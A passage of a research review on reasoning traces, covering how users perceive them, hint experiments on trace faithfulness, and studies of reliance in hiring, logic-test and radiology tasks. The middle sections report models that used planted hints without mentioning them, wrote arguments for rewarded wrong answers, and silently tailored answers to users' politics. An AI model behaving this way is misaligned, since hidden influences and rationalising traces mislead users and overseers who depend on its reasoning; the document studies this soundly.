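A trace can also impress users who check none of it, because the chatbot seems to have made an effort. Cox and colleagues studied this with 234 Americans, who told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice appeared. One group read that the chatbot would respond with empathy, and the other that it would give expert, evidence-based guidance. A third group saw no thinking.

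The empathetic thoughts raised ratings of the chatbot's empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100 compared with no thinking, and its warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. The expert thoughts raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither kind significantly changed how competent people rated the chatbot or whether they wanted to use it again. Cox and colleagues describe the expert version as seeming competent, but they base this on participants' comments rather than the competence ratings.

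Those comments often mentioned effort. A participant who saw the empathetic thoughts felt that the chatbot "was deliberating my circumstances and took time to answer me mindfully". One who saw the expert thoughts wrote that "it was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". In the group that saw no thoughts, someone complained that "the AI put minimal effort into its response". But some people found the sympathy in the displayed thoughts fake or patronising. Others expected more after reading the thoughts and were disappointed by one or two sentences of ordinary advice.

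Cox and colleagues mention the five-second wait only for the groups that saw thinking, so part of the effect may come from the wait itself. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested a pause without any trace. They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and made the chatbot wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each reply. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds (both 6.1). Trust did not differ significantly.

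Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 63 said it made little or no difference to them, and 43 interpreted it as the AI thinking or processing. Those 43 were wrong, because the researchers had set the length of the wait in advance.

Evidence from a much larger natural experiment is harder to interpret. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. When someone entered a question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or displayed a stored one at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared 265 texts that appeared both ways. Excluding ties, the same texts won 57% of votes when they appeared gradually but only 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often.

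People may give a chatbot credit for work they can watch, but nobody asked the voters about effort, and Chen and colleagues point out that gradual text may just be easier to read. Voters gave no detectable extra credit to answers that appeared more slowly than usual. This counts against the simple idea that users take a longer wait to mean more careful work, although Tan's participants waited for the first word, while these voters mostly watched text appear. The voters judged answers rather than traces, so any effect on how people see a trace is a further guess.

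A label can also explain a wait. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the words "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy. Cox and colleagues describe one by Göldi and Rietsche in which participants felt more strongly that the chatbot had behaved as they expected when it combined a brain icon with statements starting "I believe that". None of these experiments compared the same text under the heading "Thinking" and a plainer one such as "Draft", so they can't isolate the effect of the word.

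### A glimpse of a mind

The most emotional reactions come from users of DeepSeek, whose free app showed raw traces to a mass audience in January 2025. BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'* quotes a woman from Hubei province who had asked the chatbot whether she shared too much with family and friends. The trace included a reminder to be practical and empathetic in the response. "When I read its thought process, I felt so moved that I cried", she wrote on social media. She felt that DeepSeek "really tries to understand your question and get to know you as a person". Another user called the thought process beautiful. In Shine's *AI as an emotional band-aid*, a user says that DeepSeek is not always accurate but "tries hard".

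Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* calls the visible reasoning a surprise hit and compares it to an assistant who explains what they think you want, and how they plan to do it, before starting work. These reactions come from a technology columnist and from enthusiasts in articles about AI as emotional support, so although they show that some people respond to a trace as they would to an attentive person, they don't show how common this is.

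It's also unclear how literally they mean it, since people can cry over a novel without believing that its characters exist. In Cox's experiment, people who saw the empathetic thoughts were more likely to describe the chatbot in human terms, and one said the pause to think made the conversation "feel more real and human". But when asked after the conversations, the three groups did not differ significantly in how far they believed that chatbots have feelings or intelligence. Cox and colleagues included this question to check that the groups were comparable, but the answers also show no sign that two short displays of thinking had changed participants' beliefs about chatbots' minds.

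Many people attributed some kind of mind to chatbots even when few chatbots displayed a trace. In a study published in 2024 and described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming found that a majority of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users did so more.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users defer to a chatbot when its visible reasoning makes it look like something that could take over a judgment and they also believe it knows better than they do. Seeing a mind in the text isn't enough on its own, just as people wouldn't ask everyone who can think to calculate the dose of a drug. Chatbots may be especially likely to give the impression of knowing better because they combine a computer's reputation for precision with language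 that sounds like human understanding.

Lack and colleagues did not test this theory on users, and they describe the evidence from general use as largely anecdotal. Their most telling example comes from research on older medical AI tools, which gave explanations but no reasoning traces. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Someone who reads a trace as the thoughts of a superior mind may blame their own ignorance for such a contradiction and accept the answer, whereas someone who reads it as a worked solution would count the contradiction as an error.

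## How far do readers misread traces?

A trace can mislead even a careful reader in two ways. It may omit what drove the model's answer, or it may include the relevant text but the reader may misjudge how the model used it. Researchers study the first problem by experimenting on models alone and the second by testing people.

### The hint experiments

To check whether a trace mentions what drove an answer, an experimenter has to know what drove it. The usual solution is to plant a cause. In 2025, Anthropic did this with two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1:

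1. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question and noted its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a line of fake metadata containing the answer.
3. They checked that the model had really used the hint. In one case, for example, Claude switched from D to the hinted option C.
4. They looked for any mention of the hint in the trace.

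Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 did so in 39%. Some more worrying hints gave the model the correct answer along with a statement that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. Claude mentioned these 41% of the time, and R1 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

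In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer. If a hint points to fish, the trace may argue at length that fish increases the risk without mentioning the hint. A user could check every sentence of that argument and still not learn why the model chose fish.

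These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test in which R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, 20 percentage points more than in Anthropic's test. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so only 7% of the time. Reasoning models were therefore a big improvement on earlier models, though their traces still left out a lot.

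Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are now old, and results for newer models vary widely. For *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

More training of the usual kind may not help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a 2026 finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. When Anthropic trained a Claude model on difficult mathematics and programming problems, faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

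### Cues that arrive through tools

Few chatbot users will ever put a professor's hint in their question, but many chatbots can now search a person's emails or notes, and something they find there may shape the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the traces of 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, mention such influences.

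One of their scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Along with the question, the model received either a summary of the user's liberal or conservative views or raw material, such as an email chain, from which it had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had just looked it up.

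They then took the answers that sided with the user and checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than Anthropic's, because a passing mention of the user's politics doesn't count. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the cue was raw material than when it was a summary.

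Gema and colleagues also calculated how many answers followed the user's preference without any such statement:

silently tailored answers = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the preference and the trace states the decision to do so in 60% of those. Then 20% of all answers follow the preference without the trace saying so. The measured share of such answers was higher for cues from tools on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

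An instruction to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model judged the traces. A second AI judge confirmed the main findings but counted more stated decisions for every model. An answer can also match the user's politics by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any cue.

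Someone who asks a chatbot about a local vote may therefore get an answer tailored to their politics, along with a trace that looks like an independent assessment. The trace is also an unreliable way to check whether the chatbot used their emails.

### The dispute over traces as explanations

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue from results like Anthropic's that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They want the steps to be sound, the conclusion to depend on them, and the trace to include all the relevant causes. On dependence, they suggest that a statement is irrelevant if you could replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer.

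In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, when it should be 13. A few lines later, it adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside them.

Barez and colleagues count a trace as faithful only if its steps are sound, so a trace that accurately recorded a mistake would also count as unfaithful. They also show that experts make the assumption the paper criticises. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using step-by-step reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

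Kambhampati and colleagues go further and doubt that the text has any dependable meaning for users. Their main evidence comes from small models their group trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included traces of A*, a standard search method with exact rules, so the researchers could use a program to check whether each trace the models wrote was valid. A trace's validity was only loosely related to whether the model's path was correct.

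The group then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace for a different one. These models found correct paths about as often as those trained on the right traces, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Trace length was also misleading. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long trace for an open space with no walls, where the path is trivial.

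Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the excitement over R1's "aha moment", when the model wrote "aha" in its trace. They argue that the word marks a change in a person's mind, but that the only change in the model is one more token in its text. They accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but think this could be accidental. Users who need to trust an answer should check the answer itself or have someone else check it.

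The maze experiments don't prove that a large chatbot's traces are meaningless. The models in those experiments learned only from mazes, whereas a chatbot learns from a vast amount of human writing, in which one step of reasoning is usually relevant to the next.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and others reply that an incomplete trace can still be highly informative. This reply is based on an observation that Sydney Von Arx and, separately, Emmons and colleagues made in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports their observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can go straight from a hint to the hinted option, but a long calculation may depend on written intermediate results, which a reader can see.

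Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks in its experiment were not hard enough to require the trace, but it also found that faithfulness tended to be lower on harder questions. The two observations may be compatible, since a hint removes the need to work out the answer, however hard the question is.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer experimental support for the reply. They argue that any short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a model, so a missing hint may mean that the trace is incomplete rather than false. They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed it. They then examined the failed traces in other ways:

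- They replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those traces had mattered even though they didn't mention the hint.
- They had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.
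- They traced how the hint affected the answer and found that part of its influence could pass through a trace that never mentioned it.

The last result suggests that a hint can steer the argument the model writes, and that this argument then helps cause the answer. But a user still can't see why the argument went that way, and someone who asks once and reads one trace doesn't have the benefit of 16 attempts.

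Du and colleagues found signs that a cue can also make the trace largely irrelevant to the answer. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 accounts of conflicts and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that noticeably changed how likely the model was to give its final answer. With a cue suggesting the answer, only 15% did. In most of the other cases, the answer was apparently almost settled before the model wrote anything.

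How much a reader learns from a trace also depends on what else they can see. Gema and colleagues had an AI monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to identify the answers that followed the user's preference. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen answer that followed the preference as more tailored than one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Given the question, the cue, the answer and the trace, it scored 71% to 73%. Including the trace raised the score by only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and didn't detectably improve it when the cue came through a tool.

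The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can give enough insight for a particular task, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. Users often want reassurance that nothing suspicious affected an answer, but under either position, a trace that mentions nothing suspicious can't provide it. A trace that mentions a dubious source or a guess does give the reader something worth following up.

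### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

The hint experiments don't show whether people understand the text that a trace does contain. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this by asking people which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

To find the right answers, they used a removal test. They split each trace into sentences and chose one as the target. They then deleted a single earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the target depended on the deleted one. In symbols, for an earlier sentence c and a target t:

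c → t if and only if M(q, S) ≉ M(q, S without c)

Here q is the question, S is all the sentences before the target, and M(q, S) is the sentence the model writes next. The sign ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The test excludes the sentence immediately before the target, because a model would write that sentence again if it were removed.

Levy and colleagues set the models to always produce the same output for the same text, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another AI model compared the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded the rest. They checked 200 comparisons by hand and agreed with all of them.

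They applied the test to traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 on 15 school mathematics problems, and turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each had four options, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants could see how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

In one problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total (3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres). The trace begins as follows:

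| Option | Sentence in the trace |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| – | The goal: to find the weekly total |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | A proposal to look at the components first |
| – | A reminder that he does 3 sprints, 3 times a week |
| Target | "Each sprint is 60 meters." |

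Most readers would probably choose B, the only option that contains the number in the target, but the correct answer is C. Without B, the model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres, since it can take the number from the question. Without C, it instead starts a sentence about what it should perhaps find first.

Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, and the best performers earned a bonus. On average, participants got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

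Participants' backgrounds made no significant difference to their accuracy. People with a STEM degree scored 28% and others 30%. Those with a bachelor's degree scored 28% and those with a master's 29%. The 68 who were already familiar with reasoning traces scored 29%, and the 12 who weren't scored 30%. How often people used AI made no significant difference either. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, but taking longer did not make them more accurate.

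Levy and colleagues call this failure universal, but their comparisons don't support so strong a claim. Every participant had a degree, so the study can't show whether education in general helps. Scores also had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and guessing on all 50 questions would produce about 6, so there was little difference in skill for education or experience to explain.

Pooling the participants' judgments gave somewhat better results than the average participant achieved. The most popular answer was correct on 20 of the 50 questions (40%), compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the majority was also right 40% of the time, according to the body of the paper. The abstract gives 42%, which can't be exact because 42% of 25 is 10.5. Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that they have understood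 a trace.

### What the 29% hides

The overall average combines two very different results. Participants got 37.8% of the questions about R1's traces right, clearly better than chance, but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3's, which is worse than chance. Readers who simply saw no pattern would have scored about at chance, so something in the Qwen3 questions drew participants towards the wrong sentences.

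It is too early to conclude that R1's traces are easier to understand. All participants answered the same 50 questions, only about half of them from each model. The statistical comparison allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so the R1 questions may have been easier. A new set of questions could change both the gap between the models and the overall 29%.

The content of the questions raises a bigger doubt. In the sprint problem, the sentence that Levy and colleagues call crucial affects what the model writes next but adds no information about James or his sprints. They did not test whether deleting it would change the final answer. It probably wouldn't, because both models solved all of these problems, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that reasoning models are mostly robust to changes in their traces.

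A participant who chose B may also have understood more than the score reflects. The number 60 appears in both the question and B, so deleting B leaves a copy in the question. Du and colleagues point out that deletion methods in general can miss an influence when other parts of the text supply the deleted information. The model may have used B when it was present and relied on the question only after B was deleted. The removal test would give the same result if the model had never used B.

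Levy and colleagues published eight questions on which at least half of the participants agreed, and the majority was right on four and wrong on four. In the four they got wrong, the correct answer was filler twice and a fact from the problem twice. In one question the majority got right, about a dance class problem, the target line divided 16 by 4 and depended on the sentence proposing to calculate 25% of 16. Readers seem to assume that a sentence depends on whatever it follows from logically, which works when the dependencies in the model's text happen to match the logic.

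The mistake in the sprint problem is harmless for everyday oversight. A reader who wrongly thinks that B led to the target has no reason to accept a wrong total. They can still check that the 60 metres match the question and that the multiplication is right. The removal test measures something closer to the ability to predict a language model's next sentence, which few users need to do.

Another published question has more practical relevance. Kylar is buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. After 17 sentences, the model has reached the correct total of $64, and it then writes "Wait, is that right?" That line depended on the trace's first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, the model expressed no doubt at that point and went on to state the total. Most participants thought the line depended on the calculation of the reduced price.

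A reader could easily take "Wait, is that right?" as a sign that the model had noticed a possible problem or was being careful. In this case, the remark appeared or disappeared depending on whether a stock phrase was at the top of the page. Misreading it could affect whether someone trusts an answer, because users do treat such remarks as signs of effort. But this is one example, and Levy and colleagues did not ask participants how they interpreted the remark or whether they would accept the total.

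A better test for users would ask which steps affected the final answer. Du and colleagues measured this directly. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it arrived at the same answer as before. The importance of a step is the change in that share:

importance = share reaching the same answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

In a trace for a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark was about the set-up of the problem, and the chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second was about the position of one point, where the model found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Some moments of apparent doubt are thus real turning points, contrary to what Kambhampati's objection to "aha" might suggest, but the two remarks look equally important on the page.

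Du and colleagues then had AI models, rather than people, pick out the important steps from the text. A small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off wrote the traces for the main test, and only about 2% of their steps were important. AI judges not trained for the task did poorly. The researchers also trained several models for it and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each rated most important. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these steps were in fact important, close to the highest score the measurements allowed. This may be partly because the small model often introduced its wrong answer only at the end, where it is easy to find. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% of the chosen steps were important, although a score of about 72% was possible.

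If even specially trained models can't find the decisive steps in a correct solution, the text may not contain enough information to identify them. In that case, people who misjudge a trace would not be reading it badly, and more education or time would not help them much. Human readers might notice things these models missed, but in the geometry problem they would have only two similar expressions of doubt to choose between.

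## Do displayed traces make people rely on AI more?

Before chatbots displayed traces, researchers tested whether simpler explanations change how people use an AI's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes such experiments as showing that explanations can increase reliance without helping people and AI make better decisions together.

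A trace could make readers more cautious, because it may contain doubts and abandoned ideas. Two large experiments have compared people who saw some form of reasoning with people who saw none, and the reasoning did not make people more cautious in either one.

### The hiring experiment

Chen, Gao and Liang, in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play the role of hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit produced the correct decisions. The procedure was as follows:

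1. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, the same ten that the AI received.
2. For each new candidate, they first decided on their own whether to hire.
3. They then saw the recommendation of the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no reasoning with it, one saw a single paragraph, and one saw an extensive version with three lines of argument.
4. They made a final decision. Each correct decision, initial or final, earned them 7.5 cents.

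For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only the education and experience scores, as the AI did. For the other 20, they also saw a personality fit score, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. The researchers chose the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people with the same two scores but less accurate than people with all three.

Participants who were shown no reasoning watched an animation with the words "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. All participants therefore had a reason to believe that the AI reasoned, and waiting time can't explain the difference between the no-reasoning and brief-reasoning groups.

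| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement once people had extra information | 11.5 points | 8.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

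People in all three groups sensibly followed the AI less once they had information it lacked. But those who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less and benefited less from that information. One paragraph of reasoning raised agreement with the AI about as much as three, so the amount of reasoning seems to have mattered little.

Chen, Gao and Liang call agreement with the AI "trust", but it is closer to reliance. Agreement also includes every case in which a participant had already reached the same decision alone, so the 81.7% agreement rate is not the rate at which people deferred to the AI. The difference of about four points between groups is more informative.

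This difference remained even though participants first gave their own answer. This is slightly surprising, because *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to engage with the task before seeing the advice. Answering first may still have lowered reliance in all three groups, since the experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step.

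### Why a little more agreement can help or hurt

A hiring decision has only two options. If a participant disagrees with the AI, exactly one of them is right, and switching to the AI's side either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose that reasoning only ever moves people towards the AI. Its effect on accuracy is then:

change in accuracy = extra agreement × (2p − 1)

Here p is the share of the extra agreements in which the AI was right. The extra agreement improves accuracy if p is above one half and reduces it if p is below.

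With extensive reasoning, agreement was 2.0 points higher when participants had the same information as the AI, and 4.4 points higher once they had the personality scores. If the AI was right in three-quarters of the additional cases of agreement in the first condition (an invented figure), accuracy would have risen by 1.0 point. If it was right in a quarter of them in the second (also invented), accuracy would have fallen by 2.2 points.

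These invented shares happen to reproduce the reported result. The researchers measured the gain from the personality scores as accuracy with them minus accuracy without them. That gain was 18.2 points with no reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning, a drop of 3.2 points. In the example, 1.0 of those points comes from better decisions before people had the scores, and 2.2 from worse decisions afterward. The drop therefore probably overstates the harm, and Chen, Gao and Liang do report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and AI had the same information.

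Whether a trace helps therefore depends partly on whether the user or the AI knows more. Someone who asks a chatbot about the chemistry of bleach may benefit from agreeing with it more often. Someone who asks whether to accept a job offer knows things about their family, health and employer that they haven't told the chatbot, so they are more like the participants with the personality scores.

Participants saw a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning, which was also more one-sided than a raw trace. For the extensive version, the researchers asked the rewriting model for three reasons "that support the final decision". For the brief version, they asked for the first usable line of argument and ruled out conclusions like "difficult to decide".

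In their published example, the AI advises against a candidate with an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3. The brief text notes that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. It omits that the company had also hired someone with that better education and less experience. The extensive text mentions this person, but only to say that the current candidate doesn't fit that profile either.

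Participants could have found the counterexample themselves among the ten past decisions. Still, the experiment shows how a tidy argument for the AI's recommendation affects agreement. It can't show the effect of a raw trace that covers such contradictions at length.

### Law-school problems with and without a trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, did show some people raw traces. Their 559 American participants solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with an AI chat next to the problems. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. The researchers had picked problems on which the AI's answers were right exactly half the time. There were three groups:

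- **Answer only** (187 people): GPT-5 gave its answer and nothing else.
- **Full trace** (183 people): gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, displayed its raw trace. Participants then had to press a button if they wanted to see its answer.
- **Summary** (189 people): GPT-5 gave a summary of its trace together with its answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
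| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting the chatbot was (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Neither kind of trace helped people solve more problems, although the researchers had predicted that both would. Participants who saw summaries scored about the same as those who saw only answers, and those who saw full traces scored significantly lower. Yet both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more and found it more interesting.

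Comparing summaries with answers alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing anything. The summary group's trust was 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale, but it solved no more problems. It also took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, although it spent some of that time on extra rating questions about the reasoning.

The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret, most obviously because a different model was used. The researchers matched gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 on the number of problems they got right, but the two may make different kinds of mistakes and write in different styles. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which a small model may answer less well. The poorer results could therefore come from the model rather than from seeing its trace.

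The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues included it so that people would read the trace and think before seeing the answer, and they argue that this should have helped the full-trace group, if anything. But the button also let people continue without seeing the answer, so some may have had to work out the model's conclusion from a long trace.

A lower score also doesn't prove that people relied on the AI more. Someone who always copied the model would solve five problems, so full traces could have lowered the score from 6.18 to 5.46 by leading people to copy more, but they could also have done so by confusing people. The main results are scores and ratings, and don't include how often participants adopted the model's answer. In their discussion, Fernandes and colleagues say the full-trace group performed at the level of the model alone, but by their own statistical test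 the group scored significantly higher.

### How well people judged their own performance

Everyday oversight depends partly on whether people notice when a task is beyond them. Participants in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and the small differences between their estimates were not significant. People with full traces overestimated themselves the most because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice, not because the traces inflated their confidence.

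Participants' estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. The correlation was about 0.1 in the answer-only and summary groups and 0.07 in the full-trace group (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants had a reason to estimate carefully, because the researchers had promised them a bonus for getting it exactly right.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants after each problem how confident they were in their own answer. In every group, confidence was only about 5 to 7 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. To combine this with overall overconfidence, they calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result:

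Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the squared difference between a participant's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The averages were 0.289 for answers only, 0.296 for summaries and 0.342 for full traces. Someone who expressed no opinion, by leaving the confidence slider in the middle for every problem, would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three averages.

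People who said they carefully plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18). A user's claim to always check what the chatbot says may therefore be weak evidence that they do.

### What participants said they did with the reasoning

In the full-trace group, 35% of participants described using the chatbot as their main source of answers. One found it "spot on" and "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% described letting the reasoning guide them through the problem, and one of them said it "increased my confidence in selecting the right answer".

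Only 21% worked out their own answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden. One person called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

In the summary group, fewer people used the chatbot as their main source of answers (28%) and more compared its reasoning with their own (29%). One participant described what a careful reader would do: "When I disagreed with the model, I checked its reasoning against my own." If the model's reasoning wasn't persuasive, this participant kept their original answer.

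Fernandes and colleagues suggest that full traces may encourage people to hand over more of the work to the AI because the traces look thorough. However, the difference between 35% and 28% is small enough to be due to chance, and they did not analyse the answer-only group's comments in this way. Just as many people may well have copied answers when there was no reasoning to read.

### Evidence from professional work

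Participants in these two experiments were recruited online for tasks with no consequences beyond a small payment. Professionals know more about their subject and may be harder to sway. Studies of professionals mostly concern explanations that a model wrote on request, rather than the traces of reasoning models, and their results differ.

The closest match to the hiring experiment is a field experiment on real applications, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some received an AI's recommendation, and some received a recommendation with a written rationale. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), the proposals came from a competition on global health equity, the AI was GPT-4, and 72 of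 the evaluators were experts.

Over about 3,000 decisions, evaluators relied on the AI more when it gave a rationale. Lane and colleagues worry that such rationales may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that people made worse decisions, judged against an expert panel's verdict, when the AI explained its recommendations. The panel's verdict is a reasonable standard for early ideas, but it is not a known right answer like those in the logic problems.

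One experiment in medicine suggests the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

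| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists who agreed with a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists who agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, agreement means agreement with the first diagnosis on it.)

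Step-by-step explanations apparently raised agreement with right diagnoses and barely changed agreement with wrong ones, which is what one would hope for from a trace. But GPT-4 also got one more case right when it wrote step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis, which may account for part of the 7.2-point advantage. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. An analysis of all cases that adjusted for whether the AI's output was correct still favoured the step-by-step format. The question remains open because each of the two groups had only 23 or 24 radiologists and each format had only four or five wrong diagnoses.

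Other medical results are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

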